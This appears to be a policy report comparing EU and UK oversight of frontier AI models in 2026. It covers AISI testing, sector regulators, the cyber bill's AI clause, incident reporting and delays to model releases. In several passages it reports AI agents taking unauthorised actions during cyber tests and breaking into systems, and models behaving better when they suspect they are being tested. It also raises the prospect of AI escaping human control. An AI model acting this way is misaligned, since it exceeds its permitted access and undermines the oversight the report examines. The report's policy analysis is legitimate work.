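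Ten attempts also leave a wide margin of error. Three successes in ten would be unsurprising for any true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Three successes are enough to show that the attack is possible, but not to determine whether a model has crossed a 50% risk tier like the one in the earlier example of a company's safety framework.

Tests of how a model behaves can also give misleading results, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use. AISI has found that one pre-release model often considered that it might be under test.

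AISI has had trouble with containment too. Agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions during AISI's cyber tests, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It documented the episodes, which OpenAI did not do at first with the RubyGems incident. Any law that required more testing before release would also have to cover how testers contain the models.

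### What existing regulators can do

Each of the UK's sector regulators has powers over companies that use frontier models in its field, and some have powers over the developers, but none supervises the models themselves.

| Regulator | Main powers relevant to a frontier model | When they apply to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) | Act against financial firms that treat customers badly | If the developer is itself a regulated firm, or the Treasury designates it as a critical supplier |
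| Bank of England | Check that banks and insurers can manage their models and survive failures | If the Treasury designates it as a critical supplier |
| Ofcom, the communications regulator | Fine platforms and search services up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | If it runs such a service |
| Information Commissioner | Inspect, order changes and fine up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | If it uses personal data and UK data law covers it |
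| Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Demand evidence about a medical device or take it off the market | If it offers its own product for a medical purpose |

Suppose a British bank uses GPT-5 to answer customers who have fallen behind on their loans, and it gives them bad advice. The FCA can investigate the bank under its Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. It can also hold a senior manager responsible, and the bank can't defend itself by blaming OpenAI. However, the FCA has no power to make OpenAI correct the model.

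The regime for critical third parties could partly change that. Since January 2025, the Bank of England and the FCA have had rules for suppliers whose failure could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury decides which suppliers to designate. Regulators can then demand information from those suppliers, commission expert reviews and give binding directions. If a supplier doesn't comply, regulators can criticise it publicly or restrict its services to financial firms.

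The regime applies only to companies the government designates. In January 2026 the Commons Treasury Committee criticised the government for not having designated any, a year after the rules took effect. The committee wanted AI and cloud providers to be designated. Even then, the regime would mostly concern the resilience of their services to finance. The rules would cover a day-long failure of GPT-5 if every large bank used it, but not whether GPT-5 could help someone build a weapon.

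The Information Commissioner has the most direct legal power over developers, because data protection law applies to training a model as well as using it. In 2024 Meta and LinkedIn paused training on British users' data after the regulator raised concerns. Meta resumed a few months later after making it simpler for users to object. The regulator's intervention changed how Meta obtained its data but did not address how dangerous the resulting model might be.

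The medicines regulator works much like its EU counterparts, and whether a product counts as a medical device again depends on the purpose its maker claims. The regulator also runs AI Airlock, a programme in which companies and officials work out what evidence new medical AI products need.

As in the EU, the July incidents fit none of these regulators' duties well. The Next Web's *UK regulator says it is watching rogue AI agents* reported that a UK regulator confirmed in August that it was monitoring developments, and described the statement as a sign of attention rather than action.

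### Grok under British law

The most forceful British action so far over a frontier developer's product concerned Grok, the chatbot that X users had used to undress people in photos. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content. The European Commission opened its own investigation two weeks later. In February, the Information Commissioner began investigating X and xAI over their use of personal data to produce the images.

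The Online Safety Act covers content that users share on X and content in search services, but not every conversation between one person and a chatbot. Ofcom said it therefore could not investigate how the standalone Grok app created illegal images, although the app ran on the same technology as Grok on X. It could only check whether the app followed the separate rules on pornography and age checks. The government promised in February to extend the illegal-content duties to all chatbots.

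Ministers also brought into force a criminal offence of creating intimate images without consent and announced a ban on tools made for that purpose. In his October speech, Narayan said he was proud to have stood up to "the richest man in the world" and had the British position "upheld in practice", apparently referring to Elon Musk and this dispute. X restricted the feature within days of Ofcom's announcement, but several other authorities were also pressing it.

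The Grok case also shows that existing law can work quickly when the harm is visible and already illegal. The regulator could see what was wrong with the images without access to the model, but someone has to test a model to find a hidden hacking ability.

### The October 2026 package

By the autumn, the agents' attacks had increased pressure on the government. In September, peers called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) links their call to a wider debate about Britain's reliance on foreign technology. Narayan announced the government's response on 12 October.

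The government's most concrete measure was to extend a defensive programme in which two pilots had used frontier models to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre would also plan for a major incident involving AI agents, because one could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

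The other measures were at an earlier stage. Ministers said they would look at how companies could identify and report serious incidents and near misses. They also promised to give details later of support for AI verification, which means checking developers' claims about how they built and tested a model. The Cabinet Office said it would explore using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI that escapes human control. Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but the package gave the government no general power to enforce this.

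In *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Woollacott (2026) asked whether the pledges went far enough. A week later, the government moved from exploring the bill to amending it.

### The AI clause in the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill began as an update to the UK's 2018 rules on the security of essential services such as energy, transport, water and health. Ministers introduced it in the Commons on 12 November 2025, according to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). The bill extends those rules to large data centres, companies that control large electricity loads, and managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. A minister told the House of Lords in July that these providers have "deep access into their customers' systems", according to Westminster Brief.

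The government tabled its AI amendment on 19 October 2026. The stated purpose was to understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. In a critical account, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that the government could inspect AI companies, test their platforms, require them to test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that didn't comply.

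#### Whom the clause could reach

The bill as introduced could cover an AI developer as a critical supplier. A regulator could designate a company as critical only if it directly supplied an essential service, a digital service or a managed service provider, and if a failure of its systems could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life.

If an NHS hospital group buys GPT-5 from OpenAI to decide which patients need urgent appointments, OpenAI is a direct supplier, and a regulator could consider whether a failure would be serious enough to make it a critical one. If the hospitals instead buy a scheduling tool that uses GPT-5 from a British software company, that company is the direct supplier and OpenAI is an indirect one. The second arrangement is common, so a rule limited to direct suppliers would miss much of the dependence on frontier models.

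An amendment proposed by peers and published on the UK Parliament website would extend the critical-supplier clause beyond immediate contractual suppliers. Another would require ministers to review which other strategically important organisations the regime should cover.

Smith argues that if an energy company used an AI model, or built something on an open-weight one, the government's clause could bring both the model and its developer within the bill's scope. The bill would be hardest to enforce for open-weight models. An energy company can download a Chinese model without a contract with its developer, which may have no staff or assets in Britain and can't withdraw the downloaded copy.

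#### Penalties and later regulations

As introduced, the bill had two main ceilings for fines. The ceiling was £10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for less serious breaches and £17 million or 4% for more serious ones, whichever was higher in each case. If the higher ceiling applied to a developer with a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £800 million.

Much of the AI regime would come later, in secondary legislation, after a consultation with industry. Ministers can write this kind of law without a new act, and Parliament can usually only accept or reject it as a whole. Important choices still to be made include which models to test, who would do the inspections, how much notice a developer would get, and what counts as a near miss. The clause could therefore become law months or years before an inspector visits a developer.

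The bill's ordinary reporting rules are much more definite. Regulated organisations would have to give an initial notification within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Both the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre would receive the reports. The duty would also cover serious breaches that had not yet disrupted a service. If an AI agent entered a data centre's systems without damaging anything, the data centre's operator might have to report it, even if the agent's developer had no duty to do so.

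#### The power to remove a supplier

Another set of government amendments, from August, may be more useful in an emergency. They would let a senior minister order companies in critical sectors to stop buying from a particular supplier, or to restrict, disable or remove its products, on national security grounds. Martin (2026) explains in *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* that the amendments adapt the powers Britain used against Huawei equipment in its 5G networks. The government would have to announce that it had issued an order, but would not have to name the supplier.

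These powers refer to a vendor's "products or services", which suggests that they cover AI services. If they do, a minister could order the hospital group to stop using GPT-5. The order would bind the hospitals, so it would not need OpenAI's cooperation. It would not affect the model's millions of other users or stop an agent attacking Britain from abroad. The secrecy is also a problem for oversight, because other customers would not learn which model had worried the government.

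#### Where the bill stands

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December. Both houses have to agree on the same text before the bill can receive royal assent, so it was not yet law in the first days of December.

### A power over AI companies anywhere

Smith calls the clause a power to regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world", while the government presents it as protection for essential services. They are describing different parts of the same rule. The bill covers companies that provide relevant services in the UK even if they are established elsewhere, as the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains, so being based in San Francisco would not exempt a developer. But a developer with no connection to a British essential service would have a good argument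 that the clause didn't apply.

Laws of this kind also normally apply to foreign companies. The AI Act covers American developers that offer models in the EU, and a British rule that exempted foreign companies would not cover nearly all the frontier models that British hospitals and utilities use. Google DeepMind is based in London, but its parent company is American.

Smith's complaint about scrutiny is more persuasive. The government added the clause 11 months after introducing the bill, at the last stage where the Lords could make substantial changes. She expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity to examine it. The Commons did debate it in November, but debates on the other house's amendments are usually short. The clause left the details to regulations, so members had to vote on the powers without knowing how ministers would use them. Smith also fears that regulation will delay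 British access to new models.

The narrow trigger may leave out unreleased models, a drawback that critics of overreach tend to overlook. One of the two models in the Hugging Face breach was unreleased, so no British hospital or power company could have depended on it. Unless the regulations let inspectors examine all of a critical supplier's models, the clause might not cover a repeat of the incident that helped create demand for it.

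### The case ministers make

In his October speech, Narayan compared AI with the factories of the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect child workers, but the laws achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In 1833 Parliament created an inspectorate, which began with four inspectors for thousands of mills. Narayan concluded that protecting people "means more than simply passing new laws" and requires institutions with deep expertise.

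The comparison with the 1833 inspectors is a better argument for having AISI than for denying it powers. Those inspectors could enter a working mill and enforce the law against its owner, whereas AISI can enter only if the developer invites it. Narayan's argument about expertise has some merit, though. AISI has a hundred or more technical experts, compared with 36 people in the AI Office's evaluation unit, and it could test models years before the Office had any power to do so.

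Narayan also argued that one country can't solve the problem alone, because companies distribute capable models openly across borders. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants AI to be a central theme, with AISI helping to shape technical standards. Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". In August he had likewise not ruled out a law on testing before release, though he defended the voluntary system.

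Narayan gave a less convincing reason at the Labour conference a few weeks before the speech. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that Narayan said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. He said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed, and those who copy other material mainly risk a lawsuit from its owners.

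Even a complete ban on training in Britain would not remove the main risk, because almost all frontier models reach British users from abroad. In the best-known British case on AI and copyright, Getty Images dropped its claim about the training of Stability AI's image model because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Narayan also seems to expect attacks from outside the country. In October he warned that AI was likely to breach British cyber defences (Collins, 2026, *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*).

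### Whether AISI can stay close to the companies

AISI's access to models depends on developers believing that cooperation helps them. They get free testing from specialists, some of whom can draw on classified knowledge about weapons and hackers, and they can tell customers that a government examined the model. In return, AISI sees systems that most regulators don't. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) credits AISI with keeping Britain in touch with developments in the US and China, but describes its path as increasingly delicate as calls for regulation grow.

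One worry about giving AISI regulatory powers is that developers might be less willing to share unfinished models, or to discuss weaknesses frankly, if the same researchers could later recommend a fine. AISI also hires from the industry, and some of those recruits might not want to work for a regulator.

Because AISI depends on companies' goodwill, a company can decide which version of a model AISI tests and when, and AISI has a reason to be careful about publishing findings that would embarrass a company whose next model it wants to see. There is no good public evidence that AISI has softened a result for this reason, but so many results are unpublished that outsiders would struggle to find any.

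Bank supervisors manage a similar tension by holding regular private discussions with banks that know they can also be fined. Ministers could separate the roles further by leaving testing to AISI and having another regulator decide on penalties. The coming regulations under the cyber bill will be an early test, because they will have to specify who inspects developers. If AISI gets that job, it will no longer have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation.

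## Where EU and UK oversight differ at each step

Suppose an American developer that has signed the Code releases a systemic-risk model in the EU and the UK on 1 March 2027. Another company builds an agent on the model to look for security flaws in its customers' systems. On 7 June the agent strays from a customer's network into those of two hospitals, one in Antwerp and one in Leeds. It copies patient records and disables both booking systems for a day. Neither hospital does business with either company. On 9 June the developer learns of its model's part in the break-ins.

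| Date | Step | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during training | Developer expects to pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Must notify the Commission within two weeks | No duty to tell anyone |
| By 15 February | Safety framework | Must approve one and send it to the AI Office within five business days | No duty to have one |
| February | Testing before release | External evaluators, with exceptions; the AI Office's own right to test is uncertain | AISI, if the developer agrees |
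| 1 March | Release | Model report due, with the full version by 22 March at the latest; no approval needed | No report or approval needed |
| From 7 June | Hospitals find the intrusion | First report to the national cyber authority within 24 hours | First report to the health department within 72 hours, or 24 once the new bill's rules apply |
| 9 June | Developer learns of its model's role | First report to the AI Office by 14 June | No duty to tell anyone |
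| After that | Testing the model again | AI Office can require access, including to the weights | AISI can test the public version or ask for more |
| After that | Stopping the model | AI Office can restrict or withdraw it | No general power over the developer |

### From training to release

The AI Office learns about the model first, through the notification, but at that stage it receives little more than a compute figure and an explanation of how that figure was estimated. British officials have to learn about the model from the developer or the press.

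By February, AISI could know more about a model than the AI Office does. If the developer cooperates, AISI's researchers could spend weeks attacking a model that the AI Office knows only from documents. AISI had tested over 30 models by October 2025, some of them before release, according to Narayan's parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In May 2026 a minister told the Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models, according to Westminster Brief. However, "engaged with" is looser than "tested", and Google shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it.

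Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the developer measures a 40% success rate in the simulated attack, below its 50% tier, but AISI uses better tools and measures 60%. The developer disputes AISI's method and releases the model on schedule.

In the UK, AISI can only publish its result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". In the EU, the developer would have to justify its decision to the AI Office, which could run its own evaluation. But the Office would first have to learn of AISI's result. The developer must include all relevant test results in its model report, so leaving this one out would be hard to defend, though the Office might not notice the omission.

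### After the agent reaches the hospitals

The hospitals would probably notice an intruder before anyone knew it was an AI agent. Under each country's cybersecurity rules, authorities would hear about the break-in within three days. Both hospitals would normally also have 72 hours to tell their data protection authority about the copied records. The British and Belgian authorities would know similarly little at this point, because neither hospital can see which model the agent runs on.

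EU and UK oversight first differ when the developer discovers the breach. Under the Code, it has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. The two-day deadline for disrupted infrastructure applies only if the damage is irreversible, which a one-day failure of a booking system probably isn't. In the UK, the developer can choose whether to report the breach to AISI or the National Cyber Security Centre.

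Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, raised this problem after the Hugging Face breach. In a letter of 4 September, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked the government which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Three days later, Narayan told Parliament about the summer's incidents, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). Parliament was hearing about cases that organisations had chosen to disclose or that outsiders had already found.

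The EU duty could even lead to a report about Leeds, because the Act's definition of a serious incident doesn't specify where the harm must happen. A developer could argue that a law about the EU market doesn't cover a break-in confined to Britain. But here the same agent also entered a Belgian hospital, and a proper account of the incident would cover both. The AI Office might therefore learn what the model did in Leeds before any British authority did.

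The company that built the agent has no duty to report under the AI Act in either country. The Act's incident rules for AI systems cover only high-risk systems and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Belgium might not have an authority to receive such a report, since it was one of the six member states that had named neither of their AI authorities by June 2026.

AISI might produce the first technical explanation because it can test the public version at once and compare the results with those from February, whereas the AI Office has to consult the AI Board and perhaps appoint outside experts. If finding the cause requires the developer's logs or a version with fewer safeguards, AISI needs the developer's permission to examine them, but the AI Office does not.

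In both the EU and the UK, the quickest way to stop the agent is for the developer to cut off its customer's access to the model. Only the AI Office could order the developer to restrict the model, but if the agent's maker is in Texas, taking the model off the EU market would not necessarily end the maker's access. The British government's proposed power to remove a supplier would do less, because the Leeds hospital never bought anything from the developer. The cyber bill's AI clause might apply if the developer supplied a British essential service elsewhere, but only once ministers had written the regulations.

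### The ten gaps in UK oversight

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened its inquiry on 13 October. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explained why they had left over safety, and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then had to respond, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). AISI and senior officials appeared last. The committee published its report, HC 689, on 18 November and listed ten gaps it wants the government to close.

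| What the committee wants | Does the AI Act provide it? | Has the EU used it? |
|---|---|---|
| I. Definitions of harm and acceptable risk | Partly; companies set their own limits | No public decision on any company's limits |
| II. Legal powers of access to models | Yes | No known case |
| III. Independent verification of safety claims | Partly; external evaluation has exceptions | First information requests asked about it |
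| IV. Controls on internal use and training, and enforceable containment | Disputed | At issue in the OpenAI and Anthropic inquiries |
| V. Safety evidence before release | Partly; the assessment comes first, but the full report can follow release | Evidence goes to the AI Office, so outsiders can't judge it |
| VI. Mandatory incident reporting | Yes | Yes, but OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident |
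| VII. Power to restrict or halt deployment | Yes | The Commission has warned of it, but not used it |
| VIII. Stronger safeguards for irreversible release | Partly; open-weight models in the top tier need the same risk assessment | No known case |
| IX. Liability and redress | Mostly no | Victims rely on other laws |
| X. Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Reporting tool open since 2025; no known case |

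The Act clearly fills four of these gaps on paper (II, VI, VII and X). Of the four powers and duties that fill them, only incident reporting has a public record of use, and that record is mixed. The RubyGems incident is a warning for Britain too, because the government would not have learned of it through a reporting duty alone. Protecting whistleblowers might help.

The committee has also considered a wider set of reportable events than the EU's. Before the hearing, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) that it might ask companies whether they would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, models getting around safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control was failing. These events would be reportable even if they caused no harm. The German wiki incident,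 which didn't fit the Code's categories well, would probably have qualified. The drawback is that developers see deceptive behaviour in routine tests, so a regulator could receive thousands of reports unless the rule also specified how serious the behaviour must be.

The AI Office should see more evidence from independent verification than the public does in either the EU or the UK. Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, complained to the prime minister on 30 November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Under the Code, a company can redact the model report it gives the AI Office only where national security law requires it, whereas a British committee has no equivalent report to request.

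The Act helps least with liability, because its fines do not compensate anyone. A separate EU directive on defective products treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If the failed booking system delayed an operation in Antwerp and the delay injured the patient, the patient might be able to claim against the agent's maker, and possibly the developer, without proving negligence. The hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its own losses. A patient in Leeds would depend mainly on negligence law, because Parliament wrote the UK's 1987 product liability act with physical goods in mind.

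The Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objected that UK law lets developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which often have fewer resources and are worse placed to prevent harm. It also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in the UK, so some people harmed by AI have no route to redress.

### What the committee would do about them

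The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggests that five approaches may be necessary together: targeted laws for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights with remedies, criminal offences for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wants the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together, but it doesn't propose copying the AI Act.

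The UK Parliament could avoid the EU's dispute over internal tests by writing a general duty on developers to prevent harm that applied from the start of training and covered the company's own staff and computers. But "prevent harm" is vague. Without an agreed level of acceptable risk, a developer wouldn't know in advance what the duty required, and a court might have to decide after an accident.

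The government has accepted much of the reasoning but not the need for a new law. On 30 November Burnham gave the committee chairs four principles: human control, transparency with rapid incident reports, independent verification (possibly by experts embedded in the companies), and using AI for good. Byrne replied that they were similar to many of the report's own. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test models before release, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He said Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed such a law. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become the norm.

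A legal duty would have a different effect from a norm only when a developer refuses an AISI test, or accepts the test and ignores the result, as in the example. Burnham's principles do not yet provide an answer for either case.

Ministers are also cautious because, as Narayan wrote in April in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the UK believes in regulating the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. This works reasonably well for a hospital's own scheduling tool, because the hospital chose it and can switch it off, but it doesn't help the Leeds hospital with an agent that somebody else was using.

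### What the UK has that the EU is still building

AISI has far more technical staff than the AI Office's evaluation unit, but its main advantage is experience. It has tested successive models with similar methods, so it can measure trends. In May 2026 it found that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, as Narayan told Parliament. It also found that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. The AI Office would struggle to measure such trends from model reports, because each company chooses its own tests.

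AISI can also warn the top of government quickly. Its letter to Burnham dated 29 November said that companies were using AI to build their next models and that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it added that this was highly uncertain. Burnham quoted the letter to MPs the next day. He also told them that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

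The Commission plans to add testing capacity by 2027 to catch up with the UK. It can hire without amending the AI Act, but it needs the budget and has to compete with AI developers for staff. The UK's task is harder in one respect because AISI cannot gain a right of access without legislation.

British officials worry that AISI would lose its early access to American tools if the UK created a new regulator, according to a Guardian report relayed by Constantin. That access recently allowed AISI to find that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. If a threat to regulate is enough to end the access, a commercial dispute or a change of policy in Washington could end it too.

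### Problems that neither side has solved

*Internal use.* If the agent in the example had belonged to the developer and run on an unreleased model inside the company, the AI Office would face the same dispute about the testing exemption as in its first cases. British authorities would have even weaker grounds to act, because the cyber bill depends on a link to an essential service. This gap is becoming more important as companies use unreleased models to develop their successors, because a model that no government has examined could affect the safety of later ones.

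*Open weights.* If the developer had published the weights on 1 March, nobody could have cut off the agent in June, because the agent's maker would have had its own copy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects this problem to grow, because Chinese developers are releasing more open-weight models that are cheap and easy to adopt. Unlike British law, EU law requires a risk assessment before the release, but an assessment in March can't cover every tool that people will attach to the weights by June.

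*Acceptable risk.* The developer set the threshold for its next cyber tier at a 50% success rate. Neither the Commission nor the British government has said whether that is too high, or what chance of an agent disabling a hospital would be tolerable. In a late 2024 speech, AISI spoke of governments defining red lines and agreeing how to respond as models approached them. Two years later, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a House of Commons Library briefing, describes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how to reduce them.

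The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks society should accept. That would be more legitimate than leaving the decision to a company that profits from the release. It is difficult to choose a measure that will still be useful for the next model, since a 50% success rate on one simulated network means little once testers have built a harder one. The AI Office could start smaller, by publishing its reasons if it ever rejects a company's tier. Other developers and British ministers would learn more from one reasoned decision than from another general statement about severe risks.

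### British developers with EU customers

A London developer that offers a systemic-risk model in Paris has the same duties under the AI Act as a French developer, so the Commission could have more complete records on a British company than any British authority does.

In practice, the Commission's leverage over such a company comes from controlling the company's access to the EU market. The Commission could restrict the model in France, but it has no power to enter the company's offices in London, and a British court wouldn't automatically enforce a Commission fine. A company with large EU sales or assets would still find one hard to ignore.

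British users could benefit from EU oversight without any agreement between the EU and the UK. If the AI Office made a developer strengthen the model's training against misuse, the company would probably release the same model everywhere. A filter or an access restriction would be easier to limit to EU accounts, and it would then not protect British users.

### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland is a partial exception to the UK's separation from EU law. Under the Windsor Framework, the 2023 agreement on its post-Brexit trade, it still follows a list of EU laws, mostly on goods, so that products can cross the Irish border without checks. The EU passed the AI Act after the list was drawn up, and the Act doesn't replace any law on the list. To add the Act, the UK and the EU would have to agree in their Joint Committee, normally after a cross-community vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly. They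 had not agreed to add it by mid-2025.

A few narrow provisions of the Act appear to apply in Northern Ireland because they amend product laws already on the list, such as those for vehicles and marine equipment. These amendments concern how the Commission writes future technical rules for AI safety components in those products, and they give the AI Office no authority over frontier models there.

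In the imagined incident, a Belfast hospital would therefore be in much the same position as the one in Leeds. The border matters more for companies. A Belfast firm selling a skin-cancer checker locally must follow EU medical device law, which already applies in Northern Ireland, but not the AI Act's additional requirements. If it also sells the checker in Dublin, it will have to meet those requirements when they take effect.

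### How far AISI and the AI Office share findings

The AI Office and AISI have regular ways to compare methods. By late 2024 an international network included ten equivalents of AISI, according to a statement AISI made shortly before the network's first meeting. The EU takes part through the AI Office. Members have run joint tests, which help them check whether two teams get the same result from the same model. Both bodies also contribute to the *International AI Safety Report*, whose secretariat is at AISI.

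Sharing a confidential result about a named model is much harder. AISI signed an agreement on joint testing with its American counterpart in April 2024, but it doesn't appear to have published a similar one with the AI Office. A company might also share less with AISI if it expected AISI to pass the results to a regulator that can fine the company.

EU law restricts the confidential information that the Commission can share with the UK. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange such information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if they have an arrangement that protects it. AISI is not a regulator, so a strict reading would exclude it, although it is the body best able to understand a model report. The Commission might be able to share information with another British authority, such as one that gets powers under the cyber bill.

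In the example, AISI would have measured the 60% success rate in February, and the AI Office would have had the power to demand better safeguards before June. The simplest solution would be for the developer to agree in advance that AISI can send its results to the AI Office. The Office could encourage this by accepting AISI as an external evaluator under the Code, which would also mean the developer didn't have to commission the same test twice. AISI would have to meet the Code's requirements on expertise and independence, and developers might then be more selective about which models they let it test.

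## Whether binding rules delay or reduce access to new models

British ministers resist a testing law partly because they expect developers to respond by withholding models from Britain. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that it would be a problem if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He said that much of the race was between the US and China, and that having rules but no one to regulate was as bad as having all the players and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law.

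One argument against binding rules is that developers might keep new models from British customers and might stop giving AISI early access for testing. Most of the available evidence is about customer access.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee acknowledges that most developers of the most advanced models are in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. The two positions are compatible because Parliament can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, even though it can't easily police training abroad. This works only if developers want British customers more than they object to the test, and Reynolds doubts that they would.

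### What GovAI found in 375 releases

The main evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) released in June 2026. It covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared availability in the EU and the UK with availability in the US, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

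| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Approximate number, out of 375 | 41 | 26 |
| Share of Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for the web app only | None |

The numbers in the second row follow from the percentages. They add up to about 68, the number of cases GovAI reports, so GovAI apparently counts a model twice if it arrived late in both places.

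The percentages count models that arrived late the same as models that never arrived, so the 11% does not measure how much time Europeans lost. The only duration in the study's summary is the 71 days.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Most of the regulatory cases involved data protection law, especially how it applies to training on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. These attributions rely partly on companies' public statements, and a company that opposes a law has a reason to blame it for a delay that had several causes.

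Delays generally became less common. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that the companies had become more commercial and better at compliance, and that regulators had clarified how data protection law applied to these services.

### What the four-point gap can show

Smith cites the 7% and 11% figures as evidence that regulation already delays British access. The figures support that claim for data protection law, but they are weak evidence about the effect of a British AI law because Britain did not have one.

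The gap of four percentage points is about 15 releases in eight years, or two a year. Only the EU has the AI Act, but the Act is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because its duties for model providers applied during only the last ten of the study's 96 months, and the Commission could not fine anyone until two months after the data end. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had delayed or prevented a release. The researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026). Companies might also have held models back in anticipation of the Act, which would be hard to detect from public sources.

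The EU and the UK had broadly similar data protection rules, so the gap probably has more to do with how authorities applied the rules than with their wording. GovAI points to more aggressive enforcement in the EU and slower clarification of how the rules applied to language models. If that is right, a testing law that specified the tests, the time allowed and who decides would probably cause less delay than a vague one. The AI clause in Britain's cyber bill leaves most of those details to later regulations.

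Competition law is another possible cause. The Digital Markets Act, which applies in the EU but not the UK, restricts how the largest technology companies can favour their own products. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) lists the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act and data protection law as the reasons companies most often give for late products. In 2024 Apple cited the Digital Markets Act when it held back AI features on iPhones in the EU. Apple is not one of the four companies in the study, so the study provides little evidence about AI built into phones.

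Delays under data protection law also don't predict how developers would respond to compulsory testing. A dispute over personal data can call the whole training process into question, and a developer can't fix that in the weeks before a launch. The length of a test is more predictable, so the developer can plan for it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which normally requires external evaluation before release, and they still offer models in the EU. They may object more to a government's power to act on a test's result than to the time the test takes.

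### Four products that arrived late or in part

Several well-known delays happened before any of the AI Act's duties for models applied.

| Product | US release | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | 21 March 2023 | Same day | 13 July 2023 |
| Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app | 4 March 2024 | Same day | 14 May 2024 |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 models that process images | 25 September 2024 | Same day | Licence excluded EU-based users |
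| OpenAI's Sora video generator | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 28 February 2025 |

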